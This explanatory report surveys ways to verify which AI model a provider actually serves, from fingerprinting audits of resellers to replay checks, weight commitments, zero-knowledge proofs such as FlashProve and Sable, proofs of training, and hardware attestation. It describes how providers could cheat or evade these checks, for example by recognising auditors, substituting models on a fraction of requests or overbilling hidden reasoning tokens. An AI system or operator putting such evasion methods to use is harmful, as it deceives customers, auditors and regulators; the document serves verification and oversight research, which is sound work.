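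Eleven of the 24 endpoints looked like a different model from the advertised one, and three more matched the advertised model unusually poorly. At two of the three services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two services sold a DeepSeek reasoning model that behaved like the version without reasoning. In four of the eleven mismatches, the endpoint looked like a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little to gain from that, so careless routing or an error by the tool seems more likely than fraud.

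Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The match was unusually poor at one reseller, but the fingerprints at the other two showed no sign of a problem.

The problem also affects safety research. On one standard test of whether a model can be tricked into giving harmful answers, where a higher score means more harm, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official service and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher who relied on a reseller would have reported the model as safer than it was.

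Zhang and colleagues tested how reliable these tools were on six endpoints they set up themselves, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the claimed model was served and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

### The limits of testing outputs

The test can't identify the cause of a mismatch, and a match covers only the questions asked and the period tested. A provider that recognises an auditor can send the auditor's requests to the right model and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

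Partial substitution is also hard to detect. If a provider uses a substitute for a random fraction α of requests, the expected value of D is α² times its value under complete substitution. If the provider uses the substitute for one request in ten, the expected value is a hundred times smaller, and the tester needs far more answers to detect the substitution.

Cai and colleagues' 2025 audit study, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined the same problem in services that offer open models and considered protected hardware as a remedy. Guo, Qu and colleagues cite it in *IMMACULATE* (2026) for the point that tests of outputs alone are typically vulnerable to aggressive quantization. They also describe a form of cheating that leaves no trace in the answer. Some services hide a model's intermediate reasoning but charge for every token of it, so they can overstate the number of tokens without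 the customer being able to check.

### Running the model again

A verifier who has the weights can check a single answer by running the model again. This takes less work than producing the answer did. A service has to generate tokens one after another, because each depends on the ones before it. The verifier already has the whole answer, so the chip can process all its tokens in parallel.

TOPLOC, a scheme that Ong and colleagues published in 2025, uses this shortcut. The provider attaches a compact record of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. TOPLOC makes this record with a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar inputs, so the verifier can recompute the activations and check that they are close enough. An ordinary hash wouldn't work because the slightest rounding difference would change it completely.

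The remaining problem is that models choose words partly at random. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider can always claim an odd word was chosen by chance, as long as the model gave it some probability. *DiFR* removes that excuse by reproducing the random choice. Computers take their random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can work out which token the model should have picked each time. An honest provider's output should then differ from the verifier's mainly where rounding changes which of two tokens is picked.

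Pal and colleagues recommend that a verifier set a threshold of 15 to 20 for the total difference in a model's raw next-token scores. They tested small Llama and Qwen models on sequences of three tokens. Rerunning the unchanged model on a graphics chip shifted the scores by at most 10.9 in total. Rounding the weights to 8 bits shifted them by at least 3,499, and a single step of fine-tuning on one text shifted them by at least 471. Longer answers and larger models would need their own thresholds.

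Pal and colleagues designed a way for a customer to check these numbers without running the model herself. She encrypts her prompt in a way that still lets the provider compute on it, and hides a few test tokens at random positions. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test. The customer then compares the provider's scores for those tokens with a list that a trusted party has prepared. The test adds very little work, but computing on encrypted text is slow. The scheme also assumes that the model's weights are public.

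### Matching every bit

A tolerance always gives a dishonest provider some room. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifiers may not need one. In his experiments with two widely used programs for running language models, repeated runs on Nvidia chips gave exactly the same numbers, without any special settings, as long as five conditions stayed the same:

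- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the format that the service uses;
- the way the provider splits the model across several chips;
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines;
- the batch size at each step.

The first four rarely change while a service is running, so the provider only has to log one extra number per step. The number of other customers in the batch made a difference, but what they had written never did. The exceptions were some routines for integer-rounded weights, in which different parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order changes from run to run and can't be reproduced from a record of the settings.

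The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for an ordinary processor that imitates every rounding decision of four Nvidia chips from three generations (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that is built from two kinds of block. For the simpler kind, all the program's intermediate numbers matched those from all four chips. For the other kind, all 71 million numbers matched in a test on the A100. The program also matched the A100 on the full 36-layer model, but he doesn't report a full-model test for the other three chips.

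The match failed for very short inputs on the H100. With 100 tokens, 37.9% of the results of one matrix multiplication differed, because Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine that the emulator doesn't cover. The emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Repeated runs of several such models on real chips gave identical results, and Cankaya expects he could extend the emulator to these models.

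Exact matching can detect changes that matching within a tolerance misses. When Cankaya repeated runs on a different generation of chip without the emulator, he could still recognise a change in the weights' format, but he could not distinguish a change in batch size from the rounding differences between the chips. A provider could exploit this by adding undeclared work to a batch. Making the results independent of batch size, as Thinking Machines Lab did, would prevent even exact matching from revealing such a change. Cankaya says that approach reduces a server's speed by about 20%, although DeepSeek reports that its own version reduces speed very little.

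Software emulation is slow, but the verifier only has to check a sample. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests a day, as in the earlier sampling example. For requests of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the arithmetic alone would keep about three server processors busy all day. Imitating the chips' order of addition multiplies this by at least ten, so a verifier would need 30 or more processors. Replay also limits how much data someone could hide in a model's answers, though replay with a tolerance can't reduce that amount to zero.

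### Opening part of the record

Developers of closed models won't give a customer their weights, but they could publish a commitment to them in advance. In a commit-and-audit scheme, the developer does this, and the provider attaches to each answer a commitment to a record of the computation behind it. The verifier chooses which part of the record to inspect only after both commitments are made.

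Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the provider commit to every activation. The verifier picks a random number from the model's last layer, and the provider reveals it together with all the activations and weights that feed into it. The verifier checks that

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where aⱼ is the chosen activation, the aᵢ are its inputs, the wᵢⱼ are the weights between them and φ is a fixed function. It then picks one of those inputs at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the customer's question.

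Checking isolated numbers didn't work well, though it would be simpler. A substitute model's activations tended to conflict with the committed weights only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always goes through the later layers and ends at a question the provider can't change.

The provider can produce this evidence in milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 15 minutes in a system called zkLLM. In experiments with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the test caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the real model. But if a provider ran the right language model and tampered with the result, Anchuri and colleagues concede that their test would be very unlikely to detect it, and they leave this as an open problem. The inspection also reveals some of the weights, so a developer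 who wants to keep them all secret would need more cryptography.

IMMACULATE keeps the weights secret. The developer commits to a full-precision version of the model, and the provider commits to the scores behind each token it picks, which takes about 1 KB per token. An auditor sends requests like any other customer and identifies herself only after receiving the answers. The provider must then run the full-precision model over the same answer and prove how far that model's next-token probabilities were from those the service used. Because the second run follows the tokens in the original answer, a tiny rounding difference can't make it produce different text.

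Guo and colleagues express the gap as a distance between 0 (the same probabilities) and 1 (no overlap). The table gives the share of tokens with a distance above 0.1.

| Advertised model | Honest 16-bit service | Rounded to 8 bits | Smaller model instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

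Auditing a single request detected a smaller model at least 42% of the time, but detected 8-bit rounding only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. The thresholds were set to flag about one honest request in 100,000. That false positive rate is extrapolated, because the researchers had only a few thousand requests and none of the honest ones was flagged.

The auditor makes up for the low detection rate by repeating the test. Suppose she audits 3,000 requests a day and raises the alarm if four or more fail, which would almost never happen with an honest provider. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and each of those has a 1% chance of failing, she has at least a 30% chance of catching it on a given day. Over a month, the provider's chance of going undetected is about 0.7³⁰, or one in 44,000.

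The record-keeping slows the service by 1% or less. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so 3,000 proofs a day would add little to the workload of a service with a billion daily requests but a lot to that of one with a million. The method also assumes that the provider cheats to save money and therefore cheats often. A provider that altered a few answers for some other reason would probably escape detection. Guo and colleagues present the framework as free of trusted hardware, but their prototype produces its proofs inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor. They could use zero-knowledge proofs instead, but these would require much more computation.

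Other designs differ mostly in who does the extra work. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has announced CommitLLM, a scheme for open models that adds 12% to 14% to the provider's work. The customer can check an answer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on an ordinary processor in 1.3 milliseconds per token. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower overhead for Llama 2, with 0.97% extra time for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier, who doesn't need a graphics chip either. These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a scheme that commits to a summary of the patterns active inside the model at each token. Its overhead is 18.5% when the server handles one request at a time and at most 2.1% when it handles 32.

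Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, combine sampling with full cryptographic proofs. The provider divides the computation into chunks, commits to the numbers passed between them and proves only the chunks the verifier picks, plus those containing the question and the answer. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving all of them. But if only one chunk in the middle were false, the sample would have at most a 15% chance of including it.

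A commitment is useful to a safety auditor only if it refers to the weights that the evaluators tested. Evaluators should therefore check the published hash against the model they are testing. Otherwise, a provider could later prove that it is serving the model it committed to, even though nobody has evaluated that model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly pledged to build a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to specific weights.

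## What can be proved without revealing the weights or the data?

A provider can prove, without revealing a model's weights, that a committed set of weights produced a particular answer. In November 2026, Anthropic published a prototype that does this for a model with 400 billion parameters. Making a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally, and the proof applies to a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Proofs about training exist only for far smaller models, so a developer can't yet use one to show what data a leading model learned from.

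### Turning a model into equations

The prover has to show that it knows weights that match a published commitment, and that a fixed program, run with those weights on a given question, leads to a given answer. It begins by running the program and recording every intermediate result. Each step then becomes an equation, or constraint, between recorded numbers. If a unit multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the products, the constraint is

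y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

If all the constraints hold, the answer is right. A verifier with the whole record could check them one by one, but the record contains the weights and is very large. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves answers from open models such as Qwen2.5-32B. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the system's record holds about 600 billion numbers. The rest of the construction lets the verifier check such a record without reading it.

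The equations have to hold exactly, so the rounding differences that make honest replays disagree would make the proof fail. The provider therefore replaces the model with an integer version, in which every weight and intermediate result is a whole number and all rounding follows a fixed rule. The proof system also keeps numbers small by calculating modulo a large prime p, so numbers start again at 0 when they reach p, as hours do on a clock. An equation can then hold modulo p but be false for the actual numbers. For example, 3 + 5 equals 1 modulo 7. In Sable, p is about 2.1 billion, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already exceed 500 million, so Solberg had to prove, for every type of constraint, that neither side can reach p.

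### Checking a matrix product at random points

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large matrices. A verifier can check a matrix product with much less computation than calculating it requires. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

After the prover has committed to C, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 10. It adds 10 times the second column of C to the first, then adds 3 times the second row of the result to the first. This reduces C to a single number:

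(19 + 10 × 22) + 3 × (43 + 10 × 50) = 239 + 1,629 = 1,868.

The same number must come out of A and B. Adding 3 times A's second row to its first gives (10, 14), and adding 10 times B's second column to its first gives (65, 87). Then

10 × 65 + 14 × 87 = 650 + 1,218 = 1,868.

If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the first calculation would have given 1,898. A prover who knew in advance that the verifier would pick 10 could cheat by raising the 43 to 53 and lowering the 50 to 49, since the two changes cancel out, so the commitment has to come before the verifier picks. If the verifier picked from Sable's 2.1 billion numbers, a false product of matrices with 8,192 rows and columns would pass for at most about one choice in 130,000. That isn't safe enough, because a prover could try again, so Sable draws its random numbers from a much larger set with about 2¹²⁴ members.

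The verifier no longer has to multiply the matrices, but it would still have to read all of A and B, and one of them holds the weights. It avoids this with sumcheck, a protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. The claim left to prove is that 10 × 65 + 14 × 87 = 1,868. The prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers:

U(z) = 10 + 4z, which gives 10 at z = 0 and 14 at z = 1;

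V(z) = 65 + 22z, which gives 65 at z = 0 and 87 at z = 1.

It multiplies the two and sends the verifier the result,

g(z) = 650 + 480z + 88z².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 650 + 1,218 = 1,868, then picks another random number, say z = 5, and calculates g(5) = 5,250. Now the prover only has to show that U(5) = 30 and V(5) = 175, whose product is 5,250. A prover with a false total would have had to send a false g, and two different quadratics give the same value for at most two choices of z.

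Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds, and in each round the prover sends only a few numbers. This leaves the verifier with two claims, each about one weighted sum of the entries of a matrix. If the matrix holds weights, the prover uses its commitment to them to prove the claim. If it holds the inputs to a layer, these are the outputs of the previous layer, so the prover proves that claim next. The proof therefore works backwards through the model, from its output to its input.

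With an ordinary hash of the weights, the prover would have to reveal all the weights to prove a claim about a weighted sum. Sable and Anthropic's system instead expand the weights with an error-correcting code and build a Merkle tree over the result. In Sable, the code doubles the length of the list, and changing even one weight changes at least half of the expanded list. The verifier can therefore detect a false opening by checking a modest number of random positions (153 in Sable).

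### Tables, files and masks

Some steps in a model, such as rounding numbers, turning scores into probabilities and applying curved functions, aren't sums of products. Expressing them as equations would take too many equations, so the designers list the permitted input-output pairs in a public table, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears there. Sable has one table with 67 million rows.

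Here too, a random number saves the verifier from checking each pair. Write each pair the prover used as a single number qᵢ, each row of the table as tⱼ, and the number of times the prover used that row as mⱼ. Then for a random x,

Σᵢ 1/(x − qᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(x − tⱼ).

A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides will almost certainly differ. But the counts also return to zero at p, so a false pair that appeared exactly p times would add nothing to the sum. Solberg's longest text needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so Sable splits them into groups smaller than p.

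In practice, the prover derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has committed to so far. It can't predict this hash before committing, so the verifier doesn't have to be present to pick the numbers. The whole exchange then becomes a file that anyone can check later on an ordinary computer.

The prover's messages so far aren't zero-knowledge, because numbers like the 30 and the 175 are weighted sums of secret values, and each one reveals a little about those values. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by adding random masks to the committed data and to the messages. Sable leaves the masks out, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights.

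### How the costs fell

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) collects the results of several earlier systems. ZKML took about an hour on 128 virtual processors to prove an answer from a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. In 2024, zkLLM proved an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters in 803 seconds on one A100 chip, thanks to the sumcheck protocol for the matrix products and a lookup method designed for the other steps. In 2025, zkGPT proved an answer from GPT-2 in about 22 seconds.

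Generating these proofs still took much more computation than generating the answers. In February 2026, Pal and colleagues described zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model. Speakers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* were more hopeful. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how the gap had narrowed over two years, and the workshop report describes real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible.

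The systems of 2026 also try to prove more of what a customer receives. DeepProve covers all the tokens a model generates in reply to a prompt, whereas some earlier work proved only part of the process. In August, a start-up called Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, which it called an alpha result. Nobody outside the company could repeat the measurement because it had not published its code.

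### FlashProve

Anthropic released its prototype, FlashProve, and the code on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the prototype with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The prover moves the weights through the GPU one piece at a time, so a single GPU with 80 GB of memory is enough if the host computer has about 290 GB.

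Before serving any requests, the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. Customers download this 6.5 MB commitment. On one H100, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The customer doesn't need the weights or a GPU to check it.

An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to the Anthropic report described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds. That is more than 5,000 times faster, although the two systems may not have run on comparable equipment.

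FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use across the test runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ordinary use here meant running vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that vLLM was processing prompts, which takes less GPU time per token than writing an answer. The ratio would probably be lower if the comparison were with a service that writes long answers. These figures are all Anthropic's, and Song notes that its technical report has not been peer-reviewed, but anyone with the right hardware can rerun the published code.

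### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. Many real conversations are longer, as are the instructions some companies put before every conversation. FlashProve works only for mixture-of-experts models, and it reveals the model's architecture.

By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the text in the window. The provider can choose to have every token of a reply checked instead, which made no measurable difference to the speed. That is plausible, since the model calculates a prediction at every position anyway. However, this option uses a looser rule that lets a token differ from the model's first choice. Solberg adds that FlashProve would accept as valid a reply that the provider had cut short.

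The bigger obstacle is that commercial services don't run the integer version of a model. They calculate with decimals and pick tokens partly at random, while FlashProve's strict rule requires the integer model's top-scoring token every time. The team scored 192 stored replies from an ordinary decimal model, and Ticong reports that none matched the integer model's top-scoring token at every position. In another of Anthropic's tests, which Solberg cites, the two versions disagreed on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token independently had a 6.8% chance of disagreeing, only about one in 1,100 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. An honest provider therefore has to serve the integer model or accept the looser rule, which also gives dishonest providers more room to cheat.

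The commitment can also serve only a limited number of batches of proofs, because each batch opens a small part of it and opening too much would put the weights at risk. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, the provider has to prepare a new commitment after about 16.5 million requests. A service with a billion requests a day would reach that limit in 24 minutes if it proved all of them, but would take more than two weeks if it proved one in 1,000.

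Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and keeps the weights secret. This covers the protocol but not all of the code. The fast C++ verifier has no such guarantee, though it agreed with a slow verifier written in Lean on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that the team won't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. The prover has no formal checks. A mistake in it shouldn't make a false proof pass, because the verifier checks the proof, but it could leak the weights. Song also points out that the Lean proof of secrecy covers single requests, while the published speeds are for batches. The time a proof takes could also reveal something about the weights, a risk the team left for later.

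A valid proof also doesn't show that the committed weights are any good. Song cites an attack by Gong, Liu and Li (2026), who showed that a provider can commit to a model that looks large but does very little real computation. This gives evaluators another reason to check that the published hash matches the model they test. Anthropic proposes FlashProve for such evaluations and suggests that regulators could use it to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic doesn't plan to maintain, and the company hasn't announced plans to use it for Claude.

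### Two alternatives from the same month

Sable and FlashProve-Next both appeared in November 2026, and neither has been peer-reviewed. They take opposite approaches to closing the gap between what a service runs and what the proof covers.

Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, closes this gap by changing how the provider runs the model. Sable defines an integer version of the model exactly, including every rounding step, the random choice of words and the point where the answer stops. The customer contributes to the random seed, so the provider can't keep trying seeds until it gets an answer it likes. Solberg also wrote the software to run this version for customers. It was slightly faster than an 8-bit decimal version of the same model on single requests, but generated text at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32 requests at once. It was also much slower at processing long prompts.

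The integer model is somewhat worse than the original. On Wikipedia text, its top choice of token matched the 16-bit model's 86.3% of the time, compared with about 94% and 95% for two common 8-bit versions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% against 88.6% on a set of school mathematics problems. Customers would have to accept this loss on every request, even if they never asked for a proof.

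Sable also doesn't keep weights secret. It uses no masks, so it is suitable only for models with public weights, or for an auditor who is allowed to learn closed ones. But customers of open models often have to deal with unknown providers, and revealing weights that are already published does the model's maker no harm. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents in GPU time.

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, instead leaves the service unchanged. It records a model's ordinary decimal calculations while the model runs. The prover later shows that a random sample of them is correct, within a rounding margin worked out for each operation. Each check starts from that operation's recorded inputs, so rounding errors can't build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of about 1.8 million honestly computed blocks of matrix calculations. The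 design also keeps hidden instructions, hidden reasoning and the architecture secret, although Song has not finished the proof of secrecy for the current version.

FlashProve-Next gives up complete coverage. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every request, or replace just under half of the tokens, and always pass. Song argues that real cheating is usually cruder. For example, a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets practically all of the calculations wrong.

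The number of samples follows from the formula for spot checks. If half of the work is false, 105 random samples all miss it with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰⁵. But the prover derives the sample from a hash and can try again with slightly different records, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is then at most

2⁶⁴ × (1/2)¹⁰⁵ = 1/2⁴¹,

or about one in two trillion. The system draws 105 samples from each of three categories of work, 315 in all. To reduce the tolerated share from a half to a tenth, it would need 2,073 samples, and proving would take about 6.6 times as long.

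| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
| Arithmetic | Integer version | Integer version, which the service also runs | The service's own decimals |
| Work checked | All | All | A random sample |
| Keeps weights secret | Yes | No | By design, with part of the proof missing |
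| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Time to make it | 72 to 94 times that of processing the prompt | 41 to 50 times that of running the integer model | About 103 times that of the answer |

The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, so they don't show which system is fastest. FlashProve-Next's figure comes from a very small model and a version in which an outsider supplies the random seed, which allows fewer samples. Song also tested a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only a handful of samples. The test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered only one component of the system and made some of the weights public.

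### Proving one request in a thousand

A service that proved every request at 72 times the normal cost would need 73 times as many GPUs. It can avoid most of this expense by proving a random sample. Suppose it handles a million requests a day and somebody else picks 1,000 of them after the answers have gone out. If an ordinary request takes one unit of GPU time, the proofs add

1,000 × 72 = 72,000 units to 1,000,000, or 7.2%.

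If each proof takes 94 times the normal computation, the 1,000 proofs would add 9.4% to the total. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could make them all in about 2.6 hours with requests of 1,024 tokens. The proofs would take up 19 GB, and one processor thread could check them in under six hours.

If the provider substituted another model on 1% of its requests, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of the substituted requests. If it did so on one request in 10,000, the chance would be only about 10% per day. As with any spot check, the provider has to commit before the sample is chosen. A missing proof also has to count as a failure, because otherwise the provider could claim that its prover had crashed.

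Song also relies on sampling. FlashProve-Next could prove only about 1% of responses if proving is to cost less than serving. The provider's fear of being caught would have to deter cheating on the rest.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic sees provable inference as a possible way to check that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs more cautiously, as a tentative "plan B" in case they mature. It proposes that inspectors instead repeat a sample of the computations on isolated machines. This takes far less computation than a proof, but the two sides must agree on a machine that is allowed to hold the weights.

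### Why training is harder to prove

Proving how a model was trained differs from proving how it produced an answer mainly in the amount of computation to be proved. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of data, and answering takes about 2. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computation as processing about 44 billion requests of 1,024 tokens. If a proof of training also took 72 times as long as the work itself, a developer that had trained for three months would need the same chips for another 18 years.

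Sampling helps less for training than for answers. A service can leave 999 of every 1,000 requests unproved because they don't affect the one it proves. But each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a single unproved step could introduce outside weights or undeclared data, and a small random sample would probably miss it.

The weights also change at every training step. FlashProve's 39-minute preparation is worthwhile because millions of requests share it. Repeating it after each step of a million-step run would take about 74 years on a single machine. A system built for training would need to commit to the weights much faster and prove that each set of weights follows from the one before.

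Training is also harder to express in integer arithmetic, because rounding errors carry over into all later steps, whereas an error made while producing an answer affects only that answer. The corrections to the weights can be very small compared with the weights, so coarse rounding may erase them. The prover must also cover the backward pass, which calculates those corrections, and the optimizer, which uses divisions and square roots, and must show that every batch came from the committed dataset.

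Researchers have managed all this for small models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model with one weight per input. They used 262,144 records with 1,024 values each. After about an hour of preparation that depended on the data, the last stage of the proof took the prover under ten minutes and the verifier about half a minute.

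Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), does the same for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The proof for each training step also proves that the previous step's proof was valid, so the final proof covers the whole run. It is about 1.6 MB and takes 0.13 seconds to check, however many steps the run had. But generating the proof takes about 15 minutes for each step of only 16 images. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months to prove, and today's leading models are thousands of times larger.

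If such proofs became practical, a developer could prove facts about its data without revealing it. For instance, it could prove that no document in its committed dataset has a hash on a list of banned works. But hashes match only exact copies, so a useful proof would need a program that recognises near copies, and the prover would have to turn that program into equations as well. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report mentions that groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are exploring proofs of the amount of computation used in training.

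A 2026 proposal is aimed at the largest training runs. The developer would commit to a full specification of the run beforehand. During training, it would commit to intermediate results in Merkle trees while the verifier observed the traffic between the machines. A general-purpose proof system would then check the actual decimal calculations, so no integer version would be needed. The proposal's 36-month timetable and single-digit overhead are estimates that nobody has tested on a run of that size. The verifier would also have to trust the equipment that observes the traffic, a kind of trust that pure cryptography was meant to make unnecessary.

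## What does trusted hardware add, and who has to be trusted?

Trusted hardware lets a verifier check which software a distant machine has loaded. It can slow an AI service by as little as 1.5% to 3%, whereas the cryptographic proofs of the previous section, which need no trusted hardware, take at least 70 times the normal computation. But the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip and believe that nobody has tampered with the machine. Tampering is a particular concern because the prover usually owns the machine. Chip makers designed today's products mainly for cloud customers who worry about the cloud company's staff and its other customers, and an inspector who suspects the machine's owner needs stronger protection.

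### Attestation step by step

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that each of the company's Blackwell chips gets a private signing key, which is fused into the silicon at the factory and can never be read by software. Nvidia vouches for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware. This is called measured boot. A separate security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), or the processor itself combines the hashes into a running value:

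new value = H(old value ∘ hash of the next component),

where H is the hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. Software can add to this value but can't reset it without restarting the machine. Changing one file, or loading the same files in another order, therefore gives a different final value.

The verifier then requests a report and includes a fresh random number in the request, so that the prover can't reuse an old report. The chip signs the final value, the random number and usually a public key that the protected program has just created.

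Next, the verifier checks the signature and compares the measured value with the expected one. Nvidia runs an online service that does this for its GPUs and the processors attached to them. But the expected value is only a hash, so somebody has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that it gives the same hash. If the developer supplies the expected value and nobody does this, a match shows only that the machine loaded what the developer wanted.

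If everything matches, a keyserver releases the secrets the program needs, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights. It encrypts them with the public key from the report so that only the protected program can read them. A machine running the wrong software doesn't get the key, so a company can use attestation to guard its weights even when no outsider is checking the company.

### What a valid report proves

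A valid report proves that a genuine chip loaded this exact software, provided that the maker's keys are safe. It doesn't prove that the software does what the developer claims. The industry calls this technology confidential computing, and Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists flaws in the application itself among the things it does not cover. The check also typically happens only at startup, so the measurement stays the same if an intruder later exploits a bug in the approved program.

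An attestation report also doesn't prove that the prover used no other machine. A provider could keep one attested server for the auditor and answer customers from ordinary servers. Customers can detect this if the protected program signs each answer with a key that exists only inside it, and they reject unsigned answers. Signing answers doesn't help verify a claim that a company did no other training, because the verifier can't tell that anything is missing when some chips never produce a report.

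### Speed and size on Nvidia's chips

In confidential mode, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so the server's owner can't read it. All data passing to the GPU is also encrypted. This mode hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured 99.8% of normal speed for matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300. The delay comes from traffic between the processor and the GPU.

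Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that each command sent to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. They then imitated one step of text generation, which involves about 181 commands. The step took 6.4 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.6 without it. When they recorded the commands in advance and sent them as one bundle, it took 2.6 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.5 without it. This explains why the same protection can reduce one service's speed by a third and barely slow another. The table also includes results from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which covers Intel processors and Nvidia's older H100.

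| Hardware | Task | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors, no GPU | Running Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Under 10% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| H100 | Running a language model | 4–8% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| One B200, software as shipped | Running Qwen3-8B | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, tuned software | Running MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
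| Eight B200s, tuned software | Running MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
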